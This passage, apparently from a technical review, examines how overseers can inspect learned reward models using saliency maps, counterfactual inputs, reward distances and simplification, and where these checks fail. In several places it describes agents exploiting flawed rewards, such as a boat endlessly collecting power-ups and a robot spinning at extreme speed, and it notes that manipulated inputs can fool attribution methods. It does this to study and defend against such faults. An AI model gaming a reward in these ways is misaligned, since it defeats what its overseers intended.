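For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. The rank correlation of signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but with absolute values it stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the test picture remained visible after several stages of randomization. With a black baseline, both methods give zero to every black pixel no matter what the network computes, so the map of a handwritten digit on a black background shows a digit even if the network has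 learned nothing. Keeping the signs is therefore also useful because an overseer who sees only absolute values could easily mistake a random network's map for a trained one's.

Passing the tests shows only that the map depends on the weights. The map could still misrepresent how the output depends on the input. A method that computed the correct gradients and then moved them to the wrong pixels, always in the same way, would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the parameter test, and draws a stronger conclusion from it than the test supports. Its maps had a low rank correlation with the originals after randomisation, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The maps were also more similar by Pearson correlation, so the result depends partly on the measure used.

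Failing the tests isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the parameter test depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the correct map was roughly known. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed a modified version of the test, and the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

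An overseer can borrow this design by training one small reward model to reward closeness to a target and another, on the same states, to reward low speed, then checking that the attributions differ accordingly. This would be worth doing even for gradients. Michaud and colleagues cited the sanity checks to support using gradients on reward models, but Adebayo and colleagues had run those checks on classifiers, and reward models could behave differently.

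### Small changes to the input

A map can depend on the model and still change a great deal when the input hardly changes. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and altered them too slightly for people to see, without changing the predicted label. In the simplest version, they randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8. On average, less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most salient pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This held for gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The overall shape of the maps didn't change much, though, so someone looking at the maps instead of the rankings might have noticed little difference.

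Deliberate alterations had larger effects. Ghorbani and colleagues changed a photograph in many small steps, each chosen to move the attribution map in a particular direction. In one case the map's bright region moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate, but they could still be manipulated.

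Small changes to the input can alter attributions when the reward function is curved, whereas a linear reward has the same gradient everywhere. For a simple curved function of a weighted sum, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that the worst small change to the input alters each gradient, relative to its size, by an amount proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are all the same size and their squares add up to 1, this sum is √n for n inputs, or about 3.5 for a robot with 12 measurements and 84 for a screen of 84 by 84 pixels. Other things being equal, attributions should therefore be steadier for short lists of measurements than for images.

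Ghorbani and colleagues don't regard the maps as wrong. A gradient measures how sensitive the network is at exactly one input, and the network was sensitive to different pixels at the two inputs. A map can therefore be fragile and still perfectly faithful, but its fragility suggests that it may describe a region too small to be of much use to an overseer. One precaution is to recompute the attributions for several slightly noisy copies of the state and disregard whatever doesn't persist. Another is to look at whole objects rather than pixels. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which studied agents rather than reward models, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of all the pixels in an object, such as the ball in Pong, and averaged the totals over a fixed set of 50 inputs. They also repeated their main analyses with other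 saliency methods.

These precautions assume that nobody is trying to mislead the overseer. But adversarial attacks can fool LIME and SHAP (a widely used method based on Shapley values), according to 2020 work by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues cited in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025).

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy completeness, which means that their attributions add up to R(x) − R(b). In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this property makes the methods less reliable for one common kind of question, namely what happens to the output if a feature changes somewhat from its present value.

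An invented example with a single feature contains most of the idea. Let v be the speed of a robot arm, let the baseline be v = 0, and suppose the arm is moving at v = 1. Three reward functions, each consisting of straight pieces, are:

| Reward from v = 0 to 0.9 | Reward from v = 0.9 to 1.1 | Attribution to speed at v = 1 | Effect of speeding up to v = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises from 0 to 0.9 | keeps rising, to 1.1 | 1 | +0.1 |
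| rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rises from 0 to 1.1 | falls to 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |

All three rewards are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual speed, so every complete method must give speed an attribution of 1. But a slight increase in speed would raise one reward, lower another and leave the third unchanged, so an overseer cannot tell from the attribution whether the reward encourages the arm to speed up.

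The proof generalises this. For any behaviour near x and any number as the attribution, there is a model that has exactly both, because its behaviour between that neighbourhood and the baseline is unconstrained. Two models can therefore have the same attribution but differ in the respect that the overseer cares about.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the method must be complete and linear, which means roughly that if the reward is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy this condition. Second, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question, as it almost always does. Third, the set of models must include simple functions with a few straight pieces, like those in the table. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet this condition.

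Under these conditions, suppose an overseer uses the attributions to decide whether a reward depends on some feature it shouldn't. Let sensitivity be the probability of raising the alarm when the dependence exists, and specificity the probability of not raising it when there is none, each in the worst case over all the models in the set. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always raising the alarm gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both strategies already reach the bound, so an overseer who uses the attributions is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

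The theorem describes the worst case, and training may never produce the awkward functions in its proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at a very simple family of functions that isn't rich enough for the theorem to apply, axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a. Even there, for suitable baselines, a complete and linear attribution had the opposite sign to the actual slope at x = 1 between a quarter and a half of the time.

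They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular measurements and three of images. They moved single features up or down by as much as 10 per cent of their range, and checked whether attributions could predict which features the model was sensitive to and which direction would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. These were small networks from 2022, and nearly all were classifiers, so the exact results may not carry over to today's reward models. The theorem still applies, because larger networks can represent more functions and so meet its conditions more easily.

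*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features fail even for extremely simple functions if the features include one correlated group, but that attributions to whole groups can succeed. This fits the driving example, where the difference between two rules was obvious from the joint effect of the human and the dog, but scoring each separately could hide it.

Several things survive the theorem. If the reward is linear, most methods recover it correctly. Gradients, which aren't complete, reliably show whether the reward is sensitive to a feature if the change in the feature is small enough. And for larger changes the overseer can skip attribution altogether, change the feature and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how well this works for one feature. If n runs use random values within a distance δ, and a change in the output matters only if it reaches ε, there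 is a test that never raises a false alarm and has

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the steepest slope that the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each run has a 40 per cent chance of exposing the dependence, and five runs give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90 per cent.

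In practice L is usually unknown and may be much larger than 1, which would increase the number of runs needed, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks from the formula. Direct testing also requires the overseer to specify the feature, how far it may move and how large a change in reward would matter, whereas attribution was appealing because it might draw attention to a feature nobody had thought of.

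### Faults that leave no trace

Suppose now that the attributions are faithful in every respect. They still describe only the states that someone chose to inspect. Take a robot whose learned reward is

R = −distance + 5 × max(0, v − 3)

where distance is how far the arm is from its target and v is its speed. Below a speed of 3, the second term is zero and the reward is exactly what people want. The gradient with respect to speed is zero there. Setting the speed to zero changes nothing. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of v = 0 also give zero, because every speed between the baseline and the actual speed is below 3. LIME gives zero as well unless some of its altered copies exceed 3. All of these answers are correct, and an agent trained on this reward would still learn to wave its arm about as fast as it can.

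How many states would the overseer need to inspect to come across such a trigger? If it occurs in a fraction p of states and the overseer draws n states independently at random, the probability of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This formula has the same form as the sensitivity formula above, since both give the chance that at least one of n independent tries succeeds. A 95 per cent chance of meeting a trigger with p = 1/1,000 requires at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 states, or 2,995. The number required for a 95 per cent chance is generally about 3/p, so a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 states requires about 30,000. With 50 states, the number that Beylier and colleagues used for a different purpose, the chance of meeting a 1 in 1,000 trigger is just under 5 per cent.

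These figures are optimistic. Successive states in a run are nearly identical, so 3,000 states from 30 runs amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent draws. At 20 seconds per map, 3,000 maps would take about 17 hours to look through. And meeting the trigger is not the same as noticing it. If the overseer recognised the fault in only half of the maps that showed it, the number of states would double to about 6,000. (Half is an arbitrary figure, and experiments with people are the way to find the real one.)

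A fault this rare can still matter, because its frequency depends on how the actions are chosen. A speed above 3 may be rare in the training data and then become normal once an agent learns that it increases the reward. In Tien and colleagues' simulations, for example, a reaching robot learned to spin at speeds far outside the training data. A sample of 3,000 states without the trigger is evidence that the trigger is rare in the distribution the sample came from, but not that it will be rare in the states a trained agent visits.

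A program could average thousands of attributions and show the overseer a single ranking of features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes building a global ranking from many local explanations this way. Averages show what the reward usually depends on, but they dilute rare faults. If a feature has an attribution of 20 in one state per 1,000 and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.02, and it will rank below a feature that has an attribution of 0.1 everywhere. Ranking features by their largest attribution instead would put the first feature on top.

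The choice of inputs can also exclude the fault. Beylier and colleagues required every input to contain all the objects under study, which makes the comparison fair. If the objects were people and dogs, no input would contain a dog without a person.

Some faults are also not visible in any single state, however many the overseer inspects. In the boat race, a reward for collecting a power-up looks reasonable each time the boat collects one, but the boat can keep collecting power-ups without finishing the race. To detect the fault, an overseer has to add up the reward over a whole run and compare it with the total for a run that people would prefer.

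### Fitting a simple copy to the whole reward

Another response is to approximate the entire reward function, rather than explain individual states, with something people can read. *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (Russell and Santos, 2019) does this by fitting decision trees to a reward function. Michaud and colleagues describe this method as the closest work to their own. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether the speed is above 3, and each branch ends with a predicted reward.

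Russell and Santos then measured each feature's importance in two ways. Gini importance is the improvement in fit from all the questions that use a feature, so it describes the feature's importance over all states. LIME describes its importance at one state. They claimed that if the two rankings of features correlate well, one can trust these features as an explanation of the reward.

A local explanation that disagrees with the overall pattern may reflect a peculiarity of one state, and one that agrees is less likely to. But Michaud and colleagues argue that the reward function may contain faults that the simplified copy doesn't capture.

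Suppose a reward is 2 in half of all states and 0 in the other half, depending on whether the arm is near its target, and a faulty trigger adds 5 in one state in 1,000. The legitimate part of the reward has a variance of 1, and the trigger adds about 0.025. A tree that asks only whether the arm is near its target accounts for 97.6 per cent of the variance, which most people would consider an excellent fit, but it omits the fault completely. A larger tree might include the trigger, but with only about 2.4 per cent of the total importance, and a tree must be small for people to read it.

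Comparing the rankings wouldn't help, because at any state without the trigger, LIME would normally also give the trigger little or no weight. The two rankings would agree, and the overseer would trust an explanation that omits the fault.

Agreement also depends on the width of LIME's neighbourhood, which the overseer controls. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* tested LIME on models trained on artificial data in which different features mattered in different regions. LIME picked out the features that mattered globally when the neighbourhood was wide, and the three that mattered locally when it was a tenth as wide. An overseer can therefore often make LIME's results match the global ranking by widening the neighbourhood, without learning anything new about the reward.

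Local and global rankings can disagree even when the reward is right. A sensible driving reward, for example, depends on pedestrians when there are some on the road and on the speed limit when there are none, so its local rankings should differ from the global one. I think the test is better understood as a check on whether one ranking can summarize many than on whether the reward is right.

### Choosing which states to inspect

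An overseer can't inspect every state, so what they find depends heavily on how they choose which ones to inspect. They can draw a random sample without a theory of what might be wrong, and only a random sample supports a claim about frequency, such as the limit of 1 in 1,000 above. Sampling from the training data is the easiest option but the least useful, because a proxy reward agrees with the intended one on those states. Sampling from agents that act randomly, or from a variety of partly trained agents, covers a wider range of states.

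A trained agent will try to reach high-reward states. In the decision-tree example, the trigger raises the reward to at least 5, while no ordinary state gets more than 2. If a computer scores a million random states and sorts them by reward, about a thousand states with the trigger will come out on top, and the overseer will see the fault in the first map. This requires running the model only once per state and computing attributions only for the few states the overseer looks at.

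If the available states don't include the trigger, a program can search for inputs that raise the score. Michaud and colleagues cite related work on agents, in which Rupprecht and colleagues trained a generative model of Atari screens to find those that made a given action most or least probable. Such a search may return states that could never occur, so the overseer has to check whether an agent could reach them. Sorting by reward also misses absent penalties. A car that gets 0 for driving past a stray dog, when it should get −10, ranks the same as a car on an empty road.

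Rare states are a better place to look for absent penalties. The overseer can divide the states into groups by what they contain and inspect the same number from each group, however rare the group is. Suppose that animals appear on the road in 1 per cent of states, and that the reward is wrong in a tenth of those. The fault then occurs in 1 in 1,000 states overall. Inspecting 29 random states from the animal group gives a 95 per cent chance of finding it, whereas the same chance requires 2,995 random states from the whole collection. This reduction depends on choosing the right groups, and dividing the states by weather instead would give no reduction.

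Finally, the overseer can look where candidate rewards disagree. The four driving rewards that fit the same records disagree about a dog alone. A developer could train several reward models on the same data from different random starting points, score many states automatically with each, and show the overseer those on which the models differ most. Because comparisons determine only differences in reward, it is better to compare how the models rank pairs of states than their raw scores. Disagreement can reveal questions that the data left open, and people can often answer those directly, for instance by saying whether the car should stop for the dog. It does not reveal a fault that all the models share. If the labellers preferred a confident tone, or if none of the models received the position of the food as an input, the models may agree almost everywhere and all be wrong.

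## Testing a suspicion with altered inputs and retrained agents

An attribution can suggest that a reward depends on some feature, but confirming this takes an experiment. The overseer alters the input in one respect, predicts how the reward will change if the suspicion is right, and runs the model on this counterfactual input. In 2020, Michaud and colleagues recommended starting with saliency maps, which give a quick overview of the features that may matter, and then testing the resulting guesses with counterfactual inputs, which take longer to construct. They knew of no earlier work that applied interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions. They also trained new agents on the rewards they had inspected, and some very odd rewards produced reasonable agents.

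Michaud and colleagues trained all of their reward models by regression to predict the environment's true reward for transitions from an expert agent's runs. They expected these models to be more accurate than models trained on noisy human data, which makes the faults they found more striking. But the experiments don't include the errors that human labellers introduce, and reward models trained on comparisons may go wrong in other ways.

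### A reward for the absence of a goal

The simplest case was the small grid world mentioned earlier, where the gradients were far larger for the later state s′ than for the earlier state s. At the start of each episode, a goal block appears at random in either the top left or bottom right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Computing the environment's reward requires both states, because the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

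Since the learned reward depended almost entirely on s′, the network had to be doing a different calculation. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it gave 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere in s′ and 1 otherwise. This rule gives the correct reward on every transition in the training data, because a goal disappears only when the agent covers it. To test the guess, they constructed by hand three transitions that the environment never produces.

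| Altered transition | True reward | Reward predicted by the guess | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | 1 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, and the agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | 0 | a large negative number |

The first two results match the guess. The third doesn't quite, and it led Michaud and colleagues to a better description, in which the network gives a negative reward for the presence of goal blocks instead of a positive reward for their absence. A formula that roughly fits all three results is 1 minus the number of visible goal blocks. (In the second transition only one block is visible, because the agent covers the other.)

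The map alone could not have shown this. It located the pixels that mattered, but the researchers supplied the rule, since they knew how the correct reward worked and noticed that the map was inconsistent with it. The results of the three tests are also consistent with other rules. A network that added up the brightness of certain pixels might give similar results, and testing a transition with an unrelated object of the same shade as the goal would help to distinguish the two rules.

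### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues then trained reward models for two Atari games, with a reward of 1 whenever the player scores and 0 otherwise. These models received only s′, the four latest frames of the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, blurring the ball had the most consistent effect on the reward. This makes sense, since a ball far from the bricks can't score, and a ball close to them and moving towards them probably will. In Seaquest, blurring the score display had the most consistent effect.

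Breakout and Seaquest both display a score, but only the Seaquest model used it, because the games update the display at different times. Seaquest updates it immediately, so s′ shows the new score. Because s′ contains several successive frames, a network can detect that the digits have changed without being able to read them. Breakout updates the display one step after the point, so s′ still shows the old score and the display doesn't help predict the reward.

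To check this, Michaud and colleagues deleted the score from the screen and ran the same models again. The Breakout model still gave 0 or 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest model's output became much noisier. Both results agree with the maps. The team recommends deleting the score whenever researchers test reward learning on Atari games, since a model could otherwise predict the reward without learning anything about the game.

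### How claims about agents fared

The maps pointed to the right feature in both games, but earlier work on agents suggests this isn't guaranteed. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps, all from 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims included an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

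Atrey and colleagues proposed writing each claim in the form "these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour". They tested three such claims with Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets an experimenter change the state of the game and redraw the screen. Unlike a blur or a grey mask, this gives the network an image that the game could have drawn.

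In Breakout, players can dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind them. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which fits the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that explanation were right, the bright region should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the bright region became weaker on the left and stronger on the right, so the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

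In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by holding it fixed or replacing it with random values. The agent played worse, and how much worse depended on the change, but the score's brightness over time was nearly the same in each case. The correlations between the change in brightness and the change in the agent's results were only 0.04 to 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it carried little information about how much.

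The researchers' last claim, that enemies are brighter when they are close to the player, came from watching the game and turned out to be wrong. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between brightness and distance ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlation stayed within 0.07 of zero.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Part of this criticism applies less to reward models. Testing whether an agent aims at tunnels requires looking at many actions over time, whereas an overseer can check whether a reward falls when a goal is visible by running the model once. The result about the enemies applies equally to agents and reward models, because the mistake was in how people interpreted the maps. An overseer who looks through hundreds of maps of a reward model could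 just as easily see a pattern that isn't there.

### What agents trained on the odd rewards did

A reward can depend on the wrong thing and still train a good agent. Michaud and colleagues applied the reward model from their grid world to a new version with a goal in each corner. Its output was wrong almost everywhere. It gave about 0 instead of 1 for reaching a goal, and slightly negative values instead of 0 elsewhere. Agents trained on this reward still collected almost as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still gave a higher reward than anything else they could do.

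They did the same for the Atari games, training each agent for 10 million steps. The table gives the true reward the agents collected. All the learned rewards came from models trained with the score on the screen.

| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
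| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

With the score hidden, the Seaquest model lost its most important feature and its output was noisy, but the agent trained on it still collected 540, compared with 712 when the score was visible. The Breakout model had a sensible map and passed the test with the score removed, yet its agents did no better relative to the true reward. In these two games, neither the maps nor the altered inputs would have predicted which reward trained the better agent.

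The table supports little more than that, because it has only one figure per condition and no measure of spread. Removing the display also nearly halved the result of the Seaquest agent trained on the true reward, which doesn't depend on the display, so much of the variation may come from how the agents trained.

The comparison Tien and colleagues used to trace the spinning robot to a wrong reward can also show that poor training is to blame. In a running task called HalfCheetah, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons. Under this learned reward, an agent trained on it scored 191, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 816. The learned reward correctly gave the better agent the higher score, but training on it had failed to find behaviour that scored as well.

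Good behaviour after retraining doesn't show that the reward is right either. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states. People rank them A, B, C from best to worst, but the model has learned the order A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

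Michaud and colleagues describe a similar problem for their own grid world. If it contained an object that removed all the goal blocks when touched, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object, and the agent would collect no true reward. The overseer should therefore retrain the agent in an environment where the suspected rule and the intended one lead to different behaviour. *CoinRun*, a platform game, needs the same kind of test. According to *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), the coin in this game is always on the right, so agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. A level with the coin somewhere else would distinguish the two.

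### Why a large change in the reward may not matter

Michaud and colleagues blame the mismatch between maps and agents on the interpretability methods, which treat all changes in the output as equally important even though some large changes have no effect on the agent. For example, multiplying every reward by 100 makes every gradient 100 times as large but doesn't change the best policy.

Potential shaping is a less obvious case. It turns R into R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential and γ the discount, and the added terms cancel over a run. For a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they come to

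(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first part shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The agent has no control over the state it starts in, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return. Gleave and colleagues also recall that, conversely, any addition to the reward other than potential shaping will change the best policies for some reward and some environment.

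For example, let Φ be 5 when a light is on and 0 when it is off, and let γ be 0.9. The added reward for each transition is then as follows.

| Light in s | Light in s′ | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| off | on | 4.5 |
| on | on | −0.5 |
| on | off | −5 |

The gradient of the reward is 4.5 for the light in s′ and −5 for the light in s. An agent that switches the light on in the first step and leaves it on gains 4.5 and then loses 0.5 at every later step. With the discount, these losses add up to 4.5, so the total is zero. If the agent instead switches the light off in the second step, it gains 4.5 and loses 0.9 × 5, and the total is again zero. An overseer who looked only at the gradient could easily conclude that the light will strongly influence what the agent does.

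This suggests a simple check for rewards that are linear in a feature. If the feature has weight a in s and b in s′, it is worth b + γa at each step after the first. For the light, this is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. If the model had a weight of 4.5 on s′ but none on s, an agent could collect 4.5 at every step by keeping the light on, for a discounted total of 45. For this check, the overseer needs separate maps for s and s′ that keep their signs. With absolute values, the harmless pair of gradients would look like a stronger dependence on the light than the harmful single gradient.

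Shaping is harmless only if the potential is zero in every state where a run can end. If a run stops after ten steps with the light on, the leftover term is 5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.7, which rewards the agent for switching the light on before the end.

Small changes can matter much more. Michaud and colleagues give the example of swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states, which changes the best policy even if the two rewards are almost equal. That swap does little harm, since the second-best state is almost as good. The danger is greater when a small term is the only one that affects behaviour. Suppose a car's reward consists of the shaping term for the light and a term that adds 0.01 each time the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, when it should subtract 0.01. The gradient for the light is about 500 times as large as the gradient for failing to stop, so a ranking of features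 by attribution would put the only dangerous one last. But over a long run the shaping term adds the same amount to every policy, so the car learns never to stop for pedestrians.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point in general terms. If a reward R is not constant, then εR and −εR rank policies in opposite orders for any positive ε. Two reward functions can therefore be arbitrarily close and still produce opposite behaviour.

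The missing-goal reward worked with one goal because the transitions on which it was wrong never occurred, not because it differed from the true reward only by scaling or shaping. With two goals, it was roughly the true reward minus a constant, and a constant is a form of shaping. Errors on transitions that never occur are safe only as long as the environment stays the same, whereas scaling and shaping are safe in every environment.

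### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If scaling and shaping don't matter, one can remove them before comparing two rewards. The method of Gleave and colleagues, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), does this without training an agent. The calculation has two steps. The first replaces each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

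C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, A and S′ are states and an action drawn independently at random, and E is the average over these draws. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, known as the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The second step removes the effect of positive scaling, which doesn't change correlation.

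To see how the first step works, suppose the light is on in half of the random states. The transition that switches it on has an added reward of 4.5. The average added reward is (−0.5 − 5)/2 = −2.75 from a state with the light on, (4.5 + 0)/2 = 2.25 from a state with it off, and −0.25 over all four transitions. The standardised reward is therefore 4.5 − 0.9 × 2.75 − 2.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0. The other three transitions also give 0, so the reward added for the light has no effect on the comparison.

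The main obstacle for an overseer is that EPIC needs a second reward for comparison. In a benchmark this can be the true reward, but an overseer rarely has access to that. Gleave and colleagues suggest that in such cases one can compare learned rewards with each other and look for clusters, reasoning that a result several methods reach is more likely to be correct. An overseer could then inspect one model from each cluster. This misses any fault that all the models share, as does searching for states on which models disagree.

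A small distance also comes with a guarantee. If an agent is optimal for the learned reward, its loss under the other reward is at most

16 K ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the other reward. K measures how much more often the optimal agents make some transition than it appears in the coverage distribution, and it is never below 1. The bound can be very loose. If every reward is either 1 or −1, no two policies can differ by more than 2/(1 − γ) anyway, so the guarantee is informative only when the distance is below 1/(8K). If the agents make some transition ten times as often as the coverage distribution includes it, the distance must be below 0.0125.

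Skalse and colleagues also object that the guarantee covers only optimal policies, while real training usually stops short of the optimum, and that EPIC gives no bound at all under their own definition of worst-case loss. Their STARC distances bound the loss from above and below for every pair of policies, by also ignoring changes that move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. But these changes are harmless only while the environment responds to actions in the same way, so a STARC distance applies to one environment, whereas EPIC was meant to be independent of the environment. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), computing EPIC's standardised reward exactly requires access to all transitions, which is feasible only in small environments, so the standardised reward has to be estimated from samples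 in larger ones.

The choice of transitions can also reverse the result. Gleave and colleagues found EPIC fairly robust to this choice in their tests, but Tien and colleagues got different results when they measured the distance between several learned rewards and the true one on two kinds of transitions. The first column below uses transitions like those in the reward model's training data, and the second uses transitions from agents as they trained on the learned reward.

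| Reward model | Distance on reward-training data | Distance on agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Trained on noisy choices | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Trained on error-free choices | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| No information about the food | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| Full information | 0.165 | 0.309 |

On the training data, the larger network looks better than the smaller one, and noisy choices look better than error-free ones. Both comparisons reverse on the agents' behaviour, which is what matters. The differences in the first column are small, but they would mislead anyone who used them to choose a model before training an agent. The missing food stands out in both columns, so a fault that distorts the reward even on ordinary data is much easier to measure than one that appears only when an agent goes outside that data.

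### Simplifying the reward before displaying it

An overseer without a reference reward can still use the fact that many rewards are equivalent. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) proposed displaying, instead of the learned reward, the simplest reward that differs from it only by shaping. A program searches for the shaping potential Φ that minimises a measure of the resulting reward's complexity. One measure is the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are zero on most transitions. Another is the average difference between successive rewards, which favours a smooth curve. The program only needs to run the reward model, so it doesn't matter how the model works inside.

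For the reward with the light, the search could find a potential of −5 when the light is on, which cancels the shaping term and leaves only the small pedestrian term. That term would then be the largest on the map. Unlike a small decision tree, the simplified reward has the same best policies as the original, so it must still contain any fault that affects the agent.

Jenner and Gleave first tried this on rewards they had complicated themselves. In a 10-by-10 grid world, the true reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. They added various kinds of shaping, including random potentials that made the reward look like noise. Each time, the program recovered something close to the original. It also worked for a reward that favoured a particular path to the goal.

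Learned rewards were harder to interpret. Jenner and Gleave trained models on artificial demonstrations and comparisons, and the rewards still looked very noisy after simplification. For the models trained on comparisons, simplification usually made the goal somewhat easier to make out, but they did not consider the rewards easy to understand. In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, the simplified rewards were clearly simpler than the originals, though noise remained.

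The remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards, which shaping cannot remove. When the program started from a shaped version of the true reward for mountain car, it recovered a clean curve. This 2022 work used toy tasks, and the simplification was meant for plots of the reward itself. For saliency maps, Jenner and Gleave suggest instead measuring complexity by the number of features the reward depends on.

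### Comparing whole runs

Each counterfactual input so far was a single transition. An edited state may be unreachable by any sequence of actions, and a single state can't show what the model rewards over several steps. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, therefore altered the agent's actions. Their program takes part of a run and finds a different sequence of actions from the same starting state. The overseer receives both sequences with their average rewards. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, the overseer can guess that the model penalises swerving.

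There are too many alternative sequences to show them all, so the program scores each pair on six criteria. Pairs score higher if they differ a lot in reward, are otherwise similar, are short, begin at a moment when the choice of action matters, contain plausible behaviour, and don't repeat earlier examples. A tree search for pairs with a high total score takes about 15 seconds per pair. A simpler method, which makes a few deviations from the original run and then lets the agent continue, takes about 5 seconds.

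Wehner and colleagues tested this on one learned reward, for a simulated burning building in which the agent rescues people and fights the fire. Neural networks stood in for the people who would receive the explanations. Each network learned to predict the reward from 800 pairs, described by 46 features the researchers had chosen, such as the average distance from an object. The researchers then measured the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards for new sequences. The tree search gave the best results and random pairs the worst, but no correlation was above 0.60, which corresponds to about 36 per cent of the variance. The researchers attribute this partly to the learned reward, which often gave different values to apparently similar situations.

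The stand-in differs from a human overseer in ways that probably make the method look more effective. At 20 seconds each, 800 pairs would take a person more than four hours. The 46 features also gave the network a list of things that might matter, while a person would have to work these out from the runs. But unlike the network, a person knows what burning buildings are. Wehner and colleagues state that their experiments don't show that the explanations are informative for humans. Short sequences made little difference to the network, but people may need them because they can compare only a few things at once. Predicting a reward is also a different task from recognising that it is wrong.

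Comparing runs does not always remove the effect of shaping. The shaping terms cancel over a long run, but the tree search chose sequences of fewer than three steps on average. If an agent switches on the light from the earlier example and leaves it on for three steps, shaping adds an average of (4.5 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3, or about 1.2, per step. The pair of runs would suggest that the model rewards the light, although no policy gains from it in the long run. Simplifying the reward first would avoid this.

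### Rewards learned from comparisons

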